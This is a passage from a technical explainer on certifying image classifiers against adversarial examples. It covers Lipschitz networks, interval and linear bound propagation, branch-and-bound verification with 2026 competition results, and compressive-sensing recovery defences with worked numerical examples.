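Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled the optimizer approach to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. Their network also avoids ordinary convolutions, the sliding filters that most image networks use. They prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its filter has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign. So the network shifts some of its features to neighbouring positions and mixes them with orthogonal matrices.

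These are their highest certified accuracies. For ImageNet, they trained a separate network for each radius.

| Test set | ℓ2 radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 (0.28) | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

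The smaller radii cover only tiny changes. On a 224 by 224 colour image, an attacker who spreads an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 equally over every colour value can change each one by less than a tenth of a step on the 0-to-255 scale. At radius 1, where ImageNet certificates start to cover more noticeable changes, the network's certified accuracy is well below the 37% that Cohen and colleagues achieved with smoothing on their 500 test images.

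The CIFAR-10 figures come from a network that also trained on images from a diffusion model, so size alone doesn't explain them either. Without the extra images, going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised accuracy without attack from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to a small training set. On ImageNet, they trained a two-billion-parameter network without generated images. Its certified accuracy at 36/255 was only half a percentage point higher than that of an earlier 86-million-parameter network trained with them. At radius 1 the gap was larger, 22.4% compared with 14.2%.

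### Pushing a box through the network

Bound propagation follows one particular ball through the layers and works out which scores are possible at the end, rather than using a single constant for the whole network. It suits ℓ∞ especially well because an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is a box in which each coordinate can vary independently by up to ε.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and one score:

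z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂

h₁ = max(0, z₁) and h₂ = max(0, z₂)

score = 2.4 − h₁ − h₂

The classifier returns class A if the score is positive. At the centre (0, 0) the score is 2.4. Does every input in the box of radius 1 also get class A?

Interval bound propagation, the simplest version, tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron:

1. Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so z₁ and z₂ lie between −2 and 2.
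2. ReLU removes the negative part, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2.
3. The score is at least 2.4 − 2 − 2 = −1.6.

A negative lower bound proves nothing, and no input in the box has a score of −1.6. The first neuron reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1), so no single input makes both reach 2. Interval bounds don't account for this connection between the neurons. In deep networks, the ranges usually widen further at every layer.

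Linear relaxation preserves part of the connection by bounding each neuron with a straight-line function of the inputs. ReLU is bent at zero, but when z lies between −2 and 2, its output never rises above the line that joins its two end points:

h ≤ z/2 + 1

Adding the two bounds gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2. The x₂ terms cancel, which the interval calculation missed. Since x₁ is at most 1, the score is at least 2.4 − 3 = −0.6. This bound is better, but it is still negative, so it doesn't prove robustness.

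For a box of radius ε, the intervals allow h₁ + h₂ to reach 4ε, the linear bound allows 3ε, and the true maximum is 2ε. The same network therefore gets three different radii:

| Method | Lower bound on the score at ε = 1 | Certified ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1.6 | 0.6 |
| Linear relaxation | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Exact calculation | 0.4 | 1.2 |

All the looseness here comes from unstable neurons, whose input can be either positive or negative within the ball. If a neuron's input keeps one sign throughout the ball, ReLU is linear there and the relaxation is exact. Small balls tend to have fewer unstable neurons, so they are easier to certify.

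When a neuron has a positive weight in the score, the proof also needs a line below its ReLU. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid, but the slope affects the final bound. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. It won an annual contest between verifiers in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

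### Splitting the ball until the answer is exact

The box of radius 1 is safe, but neither set of bounds proves it. Branch and bound closes the gap. When the bounds on a ball are inconclusive, the verifier splits the ball into parts, often according to the sign of an unstable neuron's input, and bounds each part separately. In the example, three parts are enough:

- If z₂ is negative, h₂ is 0. Since h₁ is at most 2, the score is at least 0.4.
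- If z₂ is not negative but z₁ is, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 2. The score is again at least 0.4.
- If neither is negative, h₁ + h₂ = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2. The score is at least 0.4.

Every input in the box belongs to one of these parts, so the whole box gets class A.

The procedure must end because the network has finitely many neurons. Once the verifier has fixed the sign of each one, the network is linear on every part, and a standard linear program finds the lowest score there. The verifier has a proof if the lowest score on every part is positive, and a counterexample otherwise. With ε = 1.3, for instance, the third part contains the point (1.3, 0), where the score is 2.4 − 2.6 = −0.2, which anyone can confirm by running the network once.

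A mixed-integer program poses the same problem to a general-purpose optimizer. It gives each unstable neuron a switch a, which must be 0 or 1. For a neuron with input between −2 and 2, the constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2a, h ≤ z + 2(1 − a)

These constraints force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0, so they describe ReLU exactly. The optimizer then finds the lowest score that satisfies all the constraints, which is 0.4 in the box of radius 1.

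If a can take any value between 0 and 1, adding the last two constraints gives 2h ≤ z + 2, or h ≤ z/2 + 1, which is the line from the linear relaxation. So the relaxation is the exact problem with fractional values of a allowed, and an optimizer tightens it by fixing these variables at 0 or 1, one at a time. The constraints also contain the neuron's lower and upper limits, so narrower limits make the initial relaxation tighter. α,β-CROWN therefore computes the limits by bound propagation before it runs a mixed-integer solver on smaller networks.

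Given enough time, a complete verifier can always decide whether a ball contains a counterexample. If the classifier is right at the centre and the true label is the same throughout the ball, every counterexample is also an adversarial example, so the verifier also decides whether the ball contains an adversarial example.

### Why enough time can be a very long time

With n unstable neurons there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs, or about 10¹⁵ for fifty neurons. Better bounds let a verifier discard many combinations at once, but the problem remains NP-complete. Brau and colleagues credit the NP-completeness proof for ReLU networks to Katz and colleagues' 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex.

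A ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Each clause of the puzzle offers three alternatives, such as "p is true, or q is false, or r is true", and a solution is a set of values that satisfies every clause. If false is 0 and true is 1, the neuron max(0, q − p − r) outputs 1 when the values break this clause and 0 when they satisfy it. Adding up one such neuron per clause counts the broken clauses. The network must also detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1. For each variable p, it computes max(0, p) − max(0, 2p − 1), which is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and positive in between, and adds the results into a second total. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input in the box from 0 to 1 makes both totals zero. That box is an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point with every coordinate at 0.5. A verifier that was fast on all networks and balls could therefore solve every 3-SAT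 puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe no program can do.

This result concerns the worst case and doesn't imply that any particular ball is hard to verify. One benchmark in the 2026 contest consists of 100 random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, encoded in much this way, and four verifiers solved all of them. Another benchmark, ACAS Xu, uses small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When it was introduced, verification took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

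### What verifiers could decide in 2026

In the contest's regular track, 13 verifiers worked on 3,373 instances, each made up of a network, a property and a time limit. Many of the properties are certified balls around an image, and others concern things like controller stability. α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties (59%) and found counterexamples to 1,182 (35%). It gave one wrong answer and left 208 instances (6%) undecided. The organizers accept a claimed proof unless another verifier finds a valid counterexample, so some of the 1,982 proofs could be wrong.

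The 6% looks better than it should, because almost a third of the instances come from safeNLP, a benchmark with tiny sentence classifiers on which α,β-CROWN decided everything. Without safeNLP, the undecided share is 9%. Most of the undecided cases belong to a few image benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Proved | Falsified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
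| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CORA, simple image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny-ImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, though in some of them the attacker can change only a single pixel. The transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters but account for over a third of the undecided properties.

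These shares also depend heavily on how the benchmark designers chose their instances. For the CIFAR-100 networks, they removed every image that plain bound propagation could certify. For the transformers, they also removed every image on which an attack succeeded. The remaining images are deliberately hard, so the table doesn't show how likely a verifier is to determine whether a ball around an ordinary photograph contains an adversarial example.

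safeNLP allows a cleaner look at what splitting adds. A deliberately basic entrant called SuperSimple runs an attack and then tries bound propagation, with no splitting at all. It found all 662 counterexamples, just as α,β-CROWN did, but it proved only 161 of the 418 safe cases. On these small networks, finding counterexamples was the easy part.

### What an undecided ball means

A timeout leaves it undecided whether the ball is safe, because the verifier's bounds were too loose to prove it and its search found no counterexample before time ran out. Someone who needs a yes-or-no answer should treat the ball as uncertified, as researchers do when they compute certified accuracy. But the ball may still be safe, so the share of undecided balls is not an estimate of how many contain adversarial examples.

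Undecided balls can leave it unclear which of two networks is more robust. Ladner and colleagues include results for six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network and left 2,994 of the 60,000 balls (5%) undecided. For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, one network had 66.0% certified accuracy and 6.6% timeouts, while a wider version had 60.3% and 14.3%. If every undecided ball were safe and its centre correctly classified, the narrower network would reach 72.6% and the wider one 74.6%, reversing their order.

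(Training for the right norm helps here. The ℓ2 ball of radius 108/255 from the Lipschitz results contains an ℓ∞ ball of about 1.95/255 on CIFAR-10. The Lipschitz network's 55.8% at that radius is therefore also a certified accuracy for a slightly smaller ℓ∞ ball, and it is well below the 66.0% of the narrower network.)

If a verifier leaves a ball undecided, more time or a different verifier may resolve it, or we can test a smaller ball. Brau and colleagues note that anyone with a complete verifier can find a radius by bisection, which means repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range. For the two-neuron network, a radius of 2 gives a counterexample, 1 is safe, 1.5 and 1.25 give counterexamples, and 1.125 is safe. After these five tests, we know the distance to the nearest change of prediction lies between 1.125 and 1.25.

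If the verifier had timed out at 1.25, we would know only that the distance lies between 1.125 and 1.5. That would be enough to show that the prediction is safe from an attacker with a budget of 1.1, but not whether it is safe from one with a budget of 1.3.

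## How do recovery-based defences bound the distance between clean and recovered inputs?

The recovery bound δ comes from a proof about the recovery map, which repairs the input before the classifier receives it. In smoothing and deterministic verification, the proof is about the classifier itself.

Bafna and colleagues designed their defence for an attacker who may change up to t pixels by any amount. The defender knows t, but not which pixels changed or by how much. Recovery is possible because a few wave patterns capture most of a natural image, and these patterns look very different from a few altered pixels.

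### Writing an image as waves

The discrete cosine transform rewrites an image of n pixels as a sum of n fixed wave patterns, which range from uniform brightness to fine stripes and checks. Each pattern is multiplied by a coefficient that sets its strength. Like a rotation, the transform preserves distances, so the ℓ2 distance between two images equals the ℓ2 distance between their lists of coefficients.

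In most natural images a few coefficients are large and the rest are close to zero, which is why JPEG files can be small. Keeping the k largest coefficients, setting the others to zero and transforming back gives the compressed image. The tail is the ℓ2 length of the discarded part.

The defence has three steps:

1. Train a network on compressed images.
2. When an input arrives, estimate the k largest coefficients of the clean image and turn them back into pixels.
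3. Classify the result.

Bafna and colleagues kept 40 of the 784 coefficients for MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and 35 for Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format. Training on compressed images reduced accuracy by less than 1% on MNIST and less than 2.5% on Fashion-MNIST.

Step 2 uses the compressed image as its target, rather than the original, because no combination of k waves can come closer to the original. Even without an attack, the compressed image differs from the original by the entire tail.

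Compressing the attacked image would not remove the attack, because one pixel with an enormous value contributes to nearly every coefficient, including the largest. The defender therefore has to work out which part of the image comes from the waves and which part comes from the altered pixels.

### Iterative Hard Thresholding on four pixels

The recovery map is an algorithm called Iterative Hard Thresholding. "Hard thresholding" means keeping the largest entries of a list and setting the rest to zero. Blumensath and Davies analysed the algorithm in *Iterative Hard Thresholding for Compressed Sensing* as a way to reconstruct a signal from few measurements. Here the measurements are the n pixels of the attacked image, and the 2n unknowns are n coefficients and n possible pixel changes.

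Let y be the attacked image and let F now stand for the transform from pixels to coefficients. The algorithm keeps separate estimates of the coefficients and the pixel changes.

1. Set both estimates to zero.
2. Subtract the estimated pixel changes from y, apply F, and keep the k largest coefficients. These are the new coefficient estimate.
3. Turn the previous round's coefficient estimate back into pixels, subtract it from y, and keep the t largest remainders. These are the new estimate of the pixel changes.
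4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, then return the coefficients.

In this example, the clean image has four pixels, (2, 2, 2, 2), and the attacker adds 10 to the third. The clean image has uniform brightness, so its only nonzero coefficient is 4, half the sum of the pixels. We set k = t = 1.

In round 1 the algorithm transforms the attacked image, (2, 2, 12, 2). The largest coefficient is again the one for uniform brightness, now 18/2 = 9. The largest pixel is 12, so the algorithm takes all 12 as its first estimate of the attacker's change. In round 2 it subtracts this estimate from the attacked image, which leaves (2, 2, 0, 2) and a coefficient of 3. Separately, it subtracts the picture from round 1, in which every pixel is 4.5, from the attacked image. The largest remainder, 7.5 at the third pixel, becomes the new estimate of the change.

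| Round | Estimated coefficient | Estimated change to the third pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 9.38 |
| 5 | 4.31 | 10.13 |
| True value | 4 | 10 |

From round 2 on, each estimate's error is half the other estimate's error in the previous round, so both approach the true values. If the attacker adds 1,000 instead of 10, the algorithm needs more rounds but ends at the same coefficient. Simply compressing the attacked image would have given a uniform brightness of 4.5 instead of 2.

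The recovery is exact here because the clean image has no tail. Suppose instead that the clean image is (2, 2, 2, 2.4), with a true coefficient of 4.2 and a tail of about 0.35. After the same attack, the estimate settles at 4.27, the value we would get by averaging every pixel except the third. The remaining error of 0.07 comes from the detail that one wave cannot represent, and a larger change to the third pixel would not increase it.

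### Why the algorithm finds the right split

The proof begins with an uncertainty principle, which makes precise the claim that a few waves can't look like a few altered pixels. Suppose no entry of F is larger than √(c/n), where c is a small constant that depends on the transform. Take a picture made of k waves, with total ℓ2 length L. Each of its pixels is a sum of k coefficients, each multiplied by an entry of size at most √(c/n). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute values of k coefficients add up to at most √k·L. So

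largest pixel ≤ √(ck/n) · L

With n = 784, k = 4 and c = 2, no pixel's value can exceed about 10% of the picture's length. The picture must therefore be spread over many pixels, whereas the attacker can change only t of them.

The next step combines the two unknowns. Let x̂ be a list with k non-zero coefficients and e a list with t non-zero pixel changes. The matrix [F⁻¹ I] turns the pair into the image F⁻¹x̂ + e. Its squared length is

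‖F⁻¹x̂ + e‖² = ‖x̂‖² + ‖e‖² + 2(F⁻¹x̂)·e

The last term measures the overlap between the waves and the altered pixels. By the uncertainty principle, (F⁻¹x̂)·e is at most √(ckt/n)·‖x̂‖‖e‖ in size. Since 2‖x̂‖‖e‖ is never more than ‖x̂‖² + ‖e‖², the matrix changes the squared length of any such pair by at most a fraction √(ckt/n). This is the restricted isometry property: the matrix nearly preserves length, as long as we restrict it to sparse inputs. (Bafna and colleagues prove the upper half of the property with an incorrect equality, but the overlap argument covers that half too.)

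Restricted isometry ensures that only one pair of at most k coefficients and at most t pixel changes can produce a given attacked image, if the distortion for 2k and 2t, which is 2√(ckt/n), is below 1. If two different pairs produced the same image, their difference would have at most 2k coefficients and 2t pixel changes, and the matrix would turn it into a blank image. The matrix can't do this to a nonzero pair that sparse when the distortion is below 1.

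A unique answer might still be hard to find. Bafna and colleagues therefore use a convergence theorem that Baraniuk and colleagues proved in 2010. If the matrix changes lengths by at most 10% for inputs with 3k coefficients and 3t pixel changes, then after T rounds the combined error of both estimates is at most

2⁻ᵀ · √(‖x̂‖² + ‖e‖²) + 4 · tail

The first term halves with each round, so if an attacker makes the changes a thousand times larger, the defender needs only about ten more rounds to compensate. The second term doesn't depend on the size of the attack, and it remains however many rounds the defender runs, because the algorithm can't distinguish the discarded detail from noise.

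Bafna and colleagues then sharpen this limit by looking at the last round. There the algorithm subtracts its estimated pixel changes from y and applies F. The resulting list differs from the clean image's coefficients only because of the error in the estimated changes. That error involves at most 2t pixels and has length at most 4 · tail. The uncertainty principle also works in this direction, so the error shifts each coefficient by at most √(2ct/n) · 4 · tail. Over k coefficients, the combined error is √k times as large:

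δ = O(√(kt/n)) · tail

The O notation omits a constant. Because F preserves distances, this is also the ℓ2 distance between the recovered image and the clean, compressed one, so δ is the recovery bound. If k and t stay fixed while n grows, δ shrinks relative to the tail.

### A gap in the last step

The sharper formula doesn't hold for every image. Bafna and colleagues write that if every coefficient is nearly right, the k largest are "trivially" nearly right too, but this fails when the k-th and next largest coefficients are almost tied.

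For example, let the clean coefficients be 10, 5.01 and 5.00, with k = 2. The compressed image keeps 10 and 5.01. If a leftover error raises the third coefficient by 0.02, the algorithm keeps 10 and 5.02 and drops 5.01. The recovered list is then (10, 0, 5.02) instead of (10, 5.01, 0), so an error of 0.02 produces a distance of about 7.1.

In such cases only the earlier limit of 4 · tail applies, which is 20 here. The sharper limit holds if the gap between the two coefficients is more than twice the largest possible shift, because then the algorithm selects the right coefficients. A defender can't check this condition on the clean image, because that image is unavailable during classification.

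### The condition that the theorem leaves out

Both limits require kt to be small compared with n. Bafna and colleagues include this condition, t = O(n/k), in their restricted isometry lemma but omit it from the statement of their main theorem, as Dhaliwal and Hambrook (2019) point out in *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise*.

The theorem is false without some such condition. An attacker who changes the last two pixels of (2, 2, 2, 2) to 12 gets (2, 2, 12, 12). Changing the first two pixels of (12, 12, 12, 12) to 2 gives the same image. Both clean images consist of a single wave, so no algorithm can tell which one the attacker changed.

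The order n/k is also about as good as any general guarantee can be, at least for the Fourier transform. A sum of k waves can produce a picture with n/k evenly spaced bright pixels and the rest black. If an attacker blacks out half of the bright pixels, the result is equally far from the full pattern and from a blank image, so no method can guarantee recovery from n/(2k) changes for every picture made of k waves. Photographs rarely look like this pattern, and recovery may often work well beyond the guarantee.

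Dhaliwal and Hambrook replace the O with numbers. Their condition for Iterative Hard Thresholding is

27ckt/n < 1

We can reconstruct the factor of 27 from the proof. The analysis needs restricted isometry for 3k coefficients and 3t pixel changes, for which the distortion is 3√(ckt/n). Selecting the largest entries can multiply an error by up to √3. The error therefore shrinks each round if 3√3·√(ckt/n) < 1, or equivalently 27ckt/n < 1. This condition is weaker than the 10% distortion limit in Bafna and colleagues' proof, which on MNIST would require kt to be at most about 1.6 even with c = 2.

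### Testing the condition on MNIST

The value of c depends on how the defender applies the cosine transform. If the 784 pixels form one long list, c = 2. Bafna and colleagues used the two-dimensional transform, which multiplies a horizontal wave by a vertical one, so c = 4. With n = 784, kt must be below 784/54 ≈ 14.5 in the one-dimensional case and below 7.3 in the two-dimensional case.

| Coefficients kept (k) | Altered pixels allowed if c = 2 | Altered pixels allowed if c = 4 |
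|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 14 | 1 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 |

With the 40 coefficients that Bafna and colleagues used for classification, the guarantee doesn't cover even one altered pixel. Recovery may still succeed, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The four-pixel example above also violates it, yet converges. Restricted isometry also shows that if an image consists of exactly 40 waves and one pixel is altered, only one combination of 40 waves and one altered pixel can explain the result, but this theorem doesn't prove that the algorithm will find it.

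Dhaliwal and Hambrook also give a weaker guarantee that allows k = 40 and t = 1 when c = 2, but its error bound depends on the size of the pixel change, so it no longer protects against arbitrarily large changes.

Larger images don't solve the problem by themselves. Keeping 40 of 784 coefficients means keeping about 5% of them. If that share stays the same as n grows, the number of altered pixels the condition allows also stays at 0.36 for c = 2. To be covered for a single pixel, the defender would have to keep fewer than 1.9% of the coefficients. Bafna and colleagues report that images instead become less sparse as they grow. They suggest correcting large images block by block, as JPEG does, but small blocks make the condition harder to meet. For a block of 8 by 8 pixels and c = 2, kt must be below 1.2, which allows one wave and one altered pixel.

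### How accurate the defence was

Bafna and colleagues tested the defence against three existing attacks. The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA) changes the pixels that most affect the network's scores, and in these tests it could change only up to a fixed number of them. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack looks for the smallest set of pixels it can change to make the network misclassify the image, so the number varies by image. The adversarial patch is a disc that makes networks classify the image as a toaster.

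| Images and attack | Altered pixels | Accuracy on clean images | Under attack | After recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, JSMA | 10 | 98.7% | 83.9% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, JSMA | 30 | 98.7% | 41.0% | 86.1% |
| MNIST, JSMA | 55 | 98.7% | 31.1% | 77.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, JSMA | 30 | 88.5% | 24.8% | 83.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, JSMA | 55 | 88.5% | 16.5% | 80.2% |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | varies | 99.0% | 0.0% | 72.8% |
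| Fashion-MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | varies | 87.8% | 0.0% | 85.7% |
| ImageNet, patch | about 5,000 | 76.4% | 12.0% | 59.7% |

The theorem doesn't explain these large improvements. With k = 40 and t = 55, kt is 2,200, which is about 150 times the limit for c = 2 and 300 times the limit for c = 4. The improvements are evidence of how the algorithm behaves on particular attacked images.

For the patch, Bafna and colleagues tried many square blocks as possible locations and ran the algorithm on each, allowing changes only inside the block. They then chose the block for which the rest of the image was sparsest. They didn't try to recover the compressed image, because a patch that works is about 80 pixels wide on a 224 by 224 image, far more than the algorithm can tolerate. With a standard network trained on uncompressed photographs, this correction reduced the share of the 700 images with "toaster"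 as the top label from 85.7% to 4.7%, but there is no recovery bound for this version.

The tests also gave the defender two advantages. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, the algorithm received the exact number of altered pixels in each image. More importantly, the attacks targeted the network without the recovery step. In their conference abstract, Bafna and colleagues claim a successful defence against "worst-case" ℓ0 adversaries, but these experiments can't establish that. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) later broke the defence with an attack on the whole system.

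### Measured error and proven error

Dhaliwal and Hambrook measured the recovery error in a setting where their theorem can apply. They kept k = 4 coefficients of each MNIST image and added random noise to an average of 1.47 pixels per image. The mean ℓ2 distance between the recovered and the compressed image was 0.19. The proven bound was about 10 higher, which made it roughly fifty times the measured error.

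Whether the theorem covers all of these images depends on c, which Dhaliwal and Hambrook don't state. The condition allows k = 4 and t = 3 if c = 2, but only one altered pixel if c = 4.

A bound of about 10 is very loose for an MNIST image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical digit has an ℓ2 length of about 9, and its compressed copy has at most that length. A blank image would therefore usually satisfy the bound.

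The bound is loose partly because these values barely satisfy the condition. For k = 4, t = 3 and c = 2, the quantity 27ckt/n is 0.83, and the proof shrinks the error in each round by a factor of its square root, 0.91. Each round also adds an error proportional to the tail. Over many rounds, these added errors build up to 1/(1 − 0.91), or about 11, times the error added in a single round. The tail is also large, because keeping only four of the 784 waves discards most of the image. Four waves can show where a digit is broadly bright or dark, but hardly its strokes.

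The low measured error is encouraging, but random noise tests only typical cases. An attacker could choose the pixels whose loss does the most damage or aim for a near-tie between coefficients. The measurement also used four-wave images, while the useful accuracy figures come from images with 35 or 40 waves. These experiments include no setting where the theorem holds and the compressed images are known to be good enough for classification.

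### Attacks that change every pixel a little

Dhaliwal and Hambrook extended the framework to attackers with ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. For an ℓ2 budget of η, they use basis pursuit, which finds the list of coefficients with the smallest sum of absolute values among those whose image lies within η of the attacked image. This favours lists with many zeros. Their theorem allows an error of up to 6η.

That is a weak result, because the attacked image lies within η of the clean one before any processing. The triangle inequality gives a bound of 2η directly, because the clean and recovered images both lie within η of the attacked one. This argument assumes only that F preserves distances, so the image doesn't need to be sparse.

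For a transform that preserves distances, basis pursuit amounts to something simple. It moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount, stopping any that reach zero, until the total ℓ2 change is η. This can help or harm. Let the clean coefficients be (4, 0, 0, 0) and η = 0.5:

- If the attacker adds (0, 0.3, 0, −0.4), basis pursuit returns about (3.71, 0.01, 0, −0.11). The distance from the clean list falls from 0.5 to 0.31.
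- If the attacker adds (−0.5, 0, 0, 0), the attacked list is (3.5, 0, 0, 0) and basis pursuit returns (3, 0, 0, 0). The distance doubles from 0.5 to 1.

The worst case for this method is exactly 2η, and an attacker can reach it by weakening a wave that the clean image contains.

No recovery map can guarantee a distance smaller than η from the clean input. Suppose η = 0.5 and the attacked list is (3.5, 0, 0, 0). The clean list could be (4, 0, 0, 0) or (3, 0, 0, 0), each with only one nonzero entry, and any single estimate is at least 0.5 away from one of them. So in the worst case, no recovery from an ℓ2 attack does better than returning the input unchanged.

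The same problem arises for ℓ∞. Brightening every pixel by η changes only the coefficient for uniform brightness, so the attacked image can be as sparse as the clean one. The two images are √n·η apart in ℓ2 distance, or 28η for MNIST. Bafna and colleagues had already noted that no algorithm can give a good solution for ℓ∞ noise. Dhaliwal and Hambrook prove a bound for this case with the Dantzig selector, which limits how far each coefficient may move and again minimizes the sum of absolute values. Such a bound can be correct, but in the worst case it can't be smaller than √n·η, the bound that holds without any recovery.

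A recovery map removes small high-frequency coefficients, so it may still improve accuracy against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks that mostly add fine detail. In *Compressive Sensing Based Adaptive Defence Against Adversarial Images*, Gupta, Chattopadhyay and Yadav (2021) object that attackers needn't add fine detail, and cite evidence that low-frequency perturbations are more effective.

### Knowing which attack to undo

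Gupta and colleagues also point out that Dhaliwal and Hambrook have different algorithms for different norms, but in practice a defender who receives an image doesn't know which kind of attacker altered it. The conference version, *Compressive Recovery Defense* (2020), still has separate algorithms, with basis pursuit for ℓ2 and ℓ0 and the Dantzig selector for ℓ∞.

Gupta and colleagues' defence chooses among four recovery methods. It scores each method based on how much of the image that method leaves unexplained, picks methods at random in proportion to their scores, and updates the scores as it runs. They also describe the attack by its effect on the coefficients instead of the pixels, so that the attack can include low frequencies.

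Under this description, if an attacker may alter a few coefficients by any amount, the result is another image with few coefficients, and recovery is impossible. Gupta and colleagues therefore assume that an attack on τ coefficients changes each by less than some small η′. Their error bound includes a multiple of τη′, the maximum size they allow for the whole perturbation. As with the ℓ2 theorem, the undefended image already satisfies a bound of this kind.

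In *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal study the conditions under which one can recover the clean signal from an attacked one and determine whether the perturbation was of type ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞.

### When an ℓ0 bound improves on doing nothing

Altered pixels don't resemble waves, so the algorithm can separate the two when the condition on kt holds. The recovered input then lies within a bounded ℓ2 distance of the clean one, however large the changes to the pixels were. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ theorems don't provide this improvement.

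Image pixel values have a fixed range. If they run from 0 to 1, changing t pixels moves the image by at most √t in ℓ2, and a defender can enforce this limit by clipping any value outside the range. With three altered pixels, clipping alone keeps the input within 1.73 of the clean image. Dhaliwal and Hambrook's proven bound of about 10 is a much weaker guarantee. Their measured error of 0.19 is well below 1.73, however, so the recovery algorithm appears to remove most of the damage from random pixel changes.

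## Are there adversarial examples within the recovery bound?

Bafna and colleagues raise this question themselves. Ideally, they write, δ would be so small that the recovery ball contained no adversarial examples, but "a small number" might remain in practice. An attacker could then alter an image in such a way that the recovery map turns it into one of them. (For this question, the recovery ball replaces the attacker's budget in the definition of an adversarial example.)

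Bafna and colleagues give two reasons why such an attack should fail. First, they believed their recovery algorithm was not differentiable, and most attacks follow gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in the input. Second, the defender could start the algorithm from random estimates instead of zeros, which would make the recovered image unpredictable. They argue that if the ball contains only a few adversarial examples, a random recovered image will almost certainly not be one of them. They did not test this randomized version.

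Neither reason proves that the defence works. The recovery theorem does not involve the classifier, so a proof also needs a result or assumption that does.

### Adding a certificate for the classifier

Let x be the clean image, u its compressed copy and r the recovered image. Suppose the recovery theorem holds with bound δ, and that the classifier f has a certified ℓ2 radius R at u that is larger than δ. Then:

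1. The attacker changes up to t pixels of x in any way.
2. By the recovery theorem, r lies within δ of u.
3. Since δ is smaller than R, r lies in the certified ball around u, so f(r) = f(u).

We assumed nothing about the attack except its budget, so the defended system returns f(u) for every image that differs from x in at most t pixels, including x itself. This turns the classifier's ℓ2 certificate into an ℓ0 certificate for the whole defence. If f(u) is correct and altering t pixels can't change the true label, no attack within the budget succeeds.

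In deployment, the defender has r but not u, but the same argument works with the certified ball centered at r. If the certified radius at r exceeds δ, then u lies in that ball and f(u) = f(r), so the user gets the answer the classifier would have given for the clean, compressed image. This may still differ from the defended system's answer to the unattacked image x, because the recovery map doesn't return exactly u for x either. A certified radius above 2δ at r rules out that difference too, because the map's output for x is at most 2δ from r.

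The defender also needs a value for δ, which depends on the tail of the clean image, but the defender sees only the attacked image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the defender can still bound the clean image's tail. An image's tail is its distance to the nearest sum of k waves, so moving the image by some distance changes its tail by at most that distance. Changing t pixels moves the image by at most √t. The clean image's tail is therefore at most the attacked image's tail plus √t, which the defender can calculate.

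### How large the proven balls are

It is difficult to find a classifier with R > δ. For four-wave MNIST images, Dhaliwal and Hambrook's proven bound was about 10, while a typical digit has an ℓ2 length of about 9. Suppose a classifier had a certified radius above 10 at the compressed copies of both a typical 3 and a typical 7. Both certified balls would contain the blank image, so the classifier would have to label it both 3 and 7, which is impossible. With δ that large, the argument can therefore cover typical digits of at most one class.

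We can calculate how small a proven δ could be from Dhaliwal and Hambrook's constants. After many rounds, their bound is τ times the tail, where

τ = √3 · √(1 + 2√(ckt/n)) / (1 − √(27ckt/n))

For MNIST with one altered pixel and c = 2, this gives:

| Waves kept (k) | Proven bound, as a multiple of the tail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4.0 |
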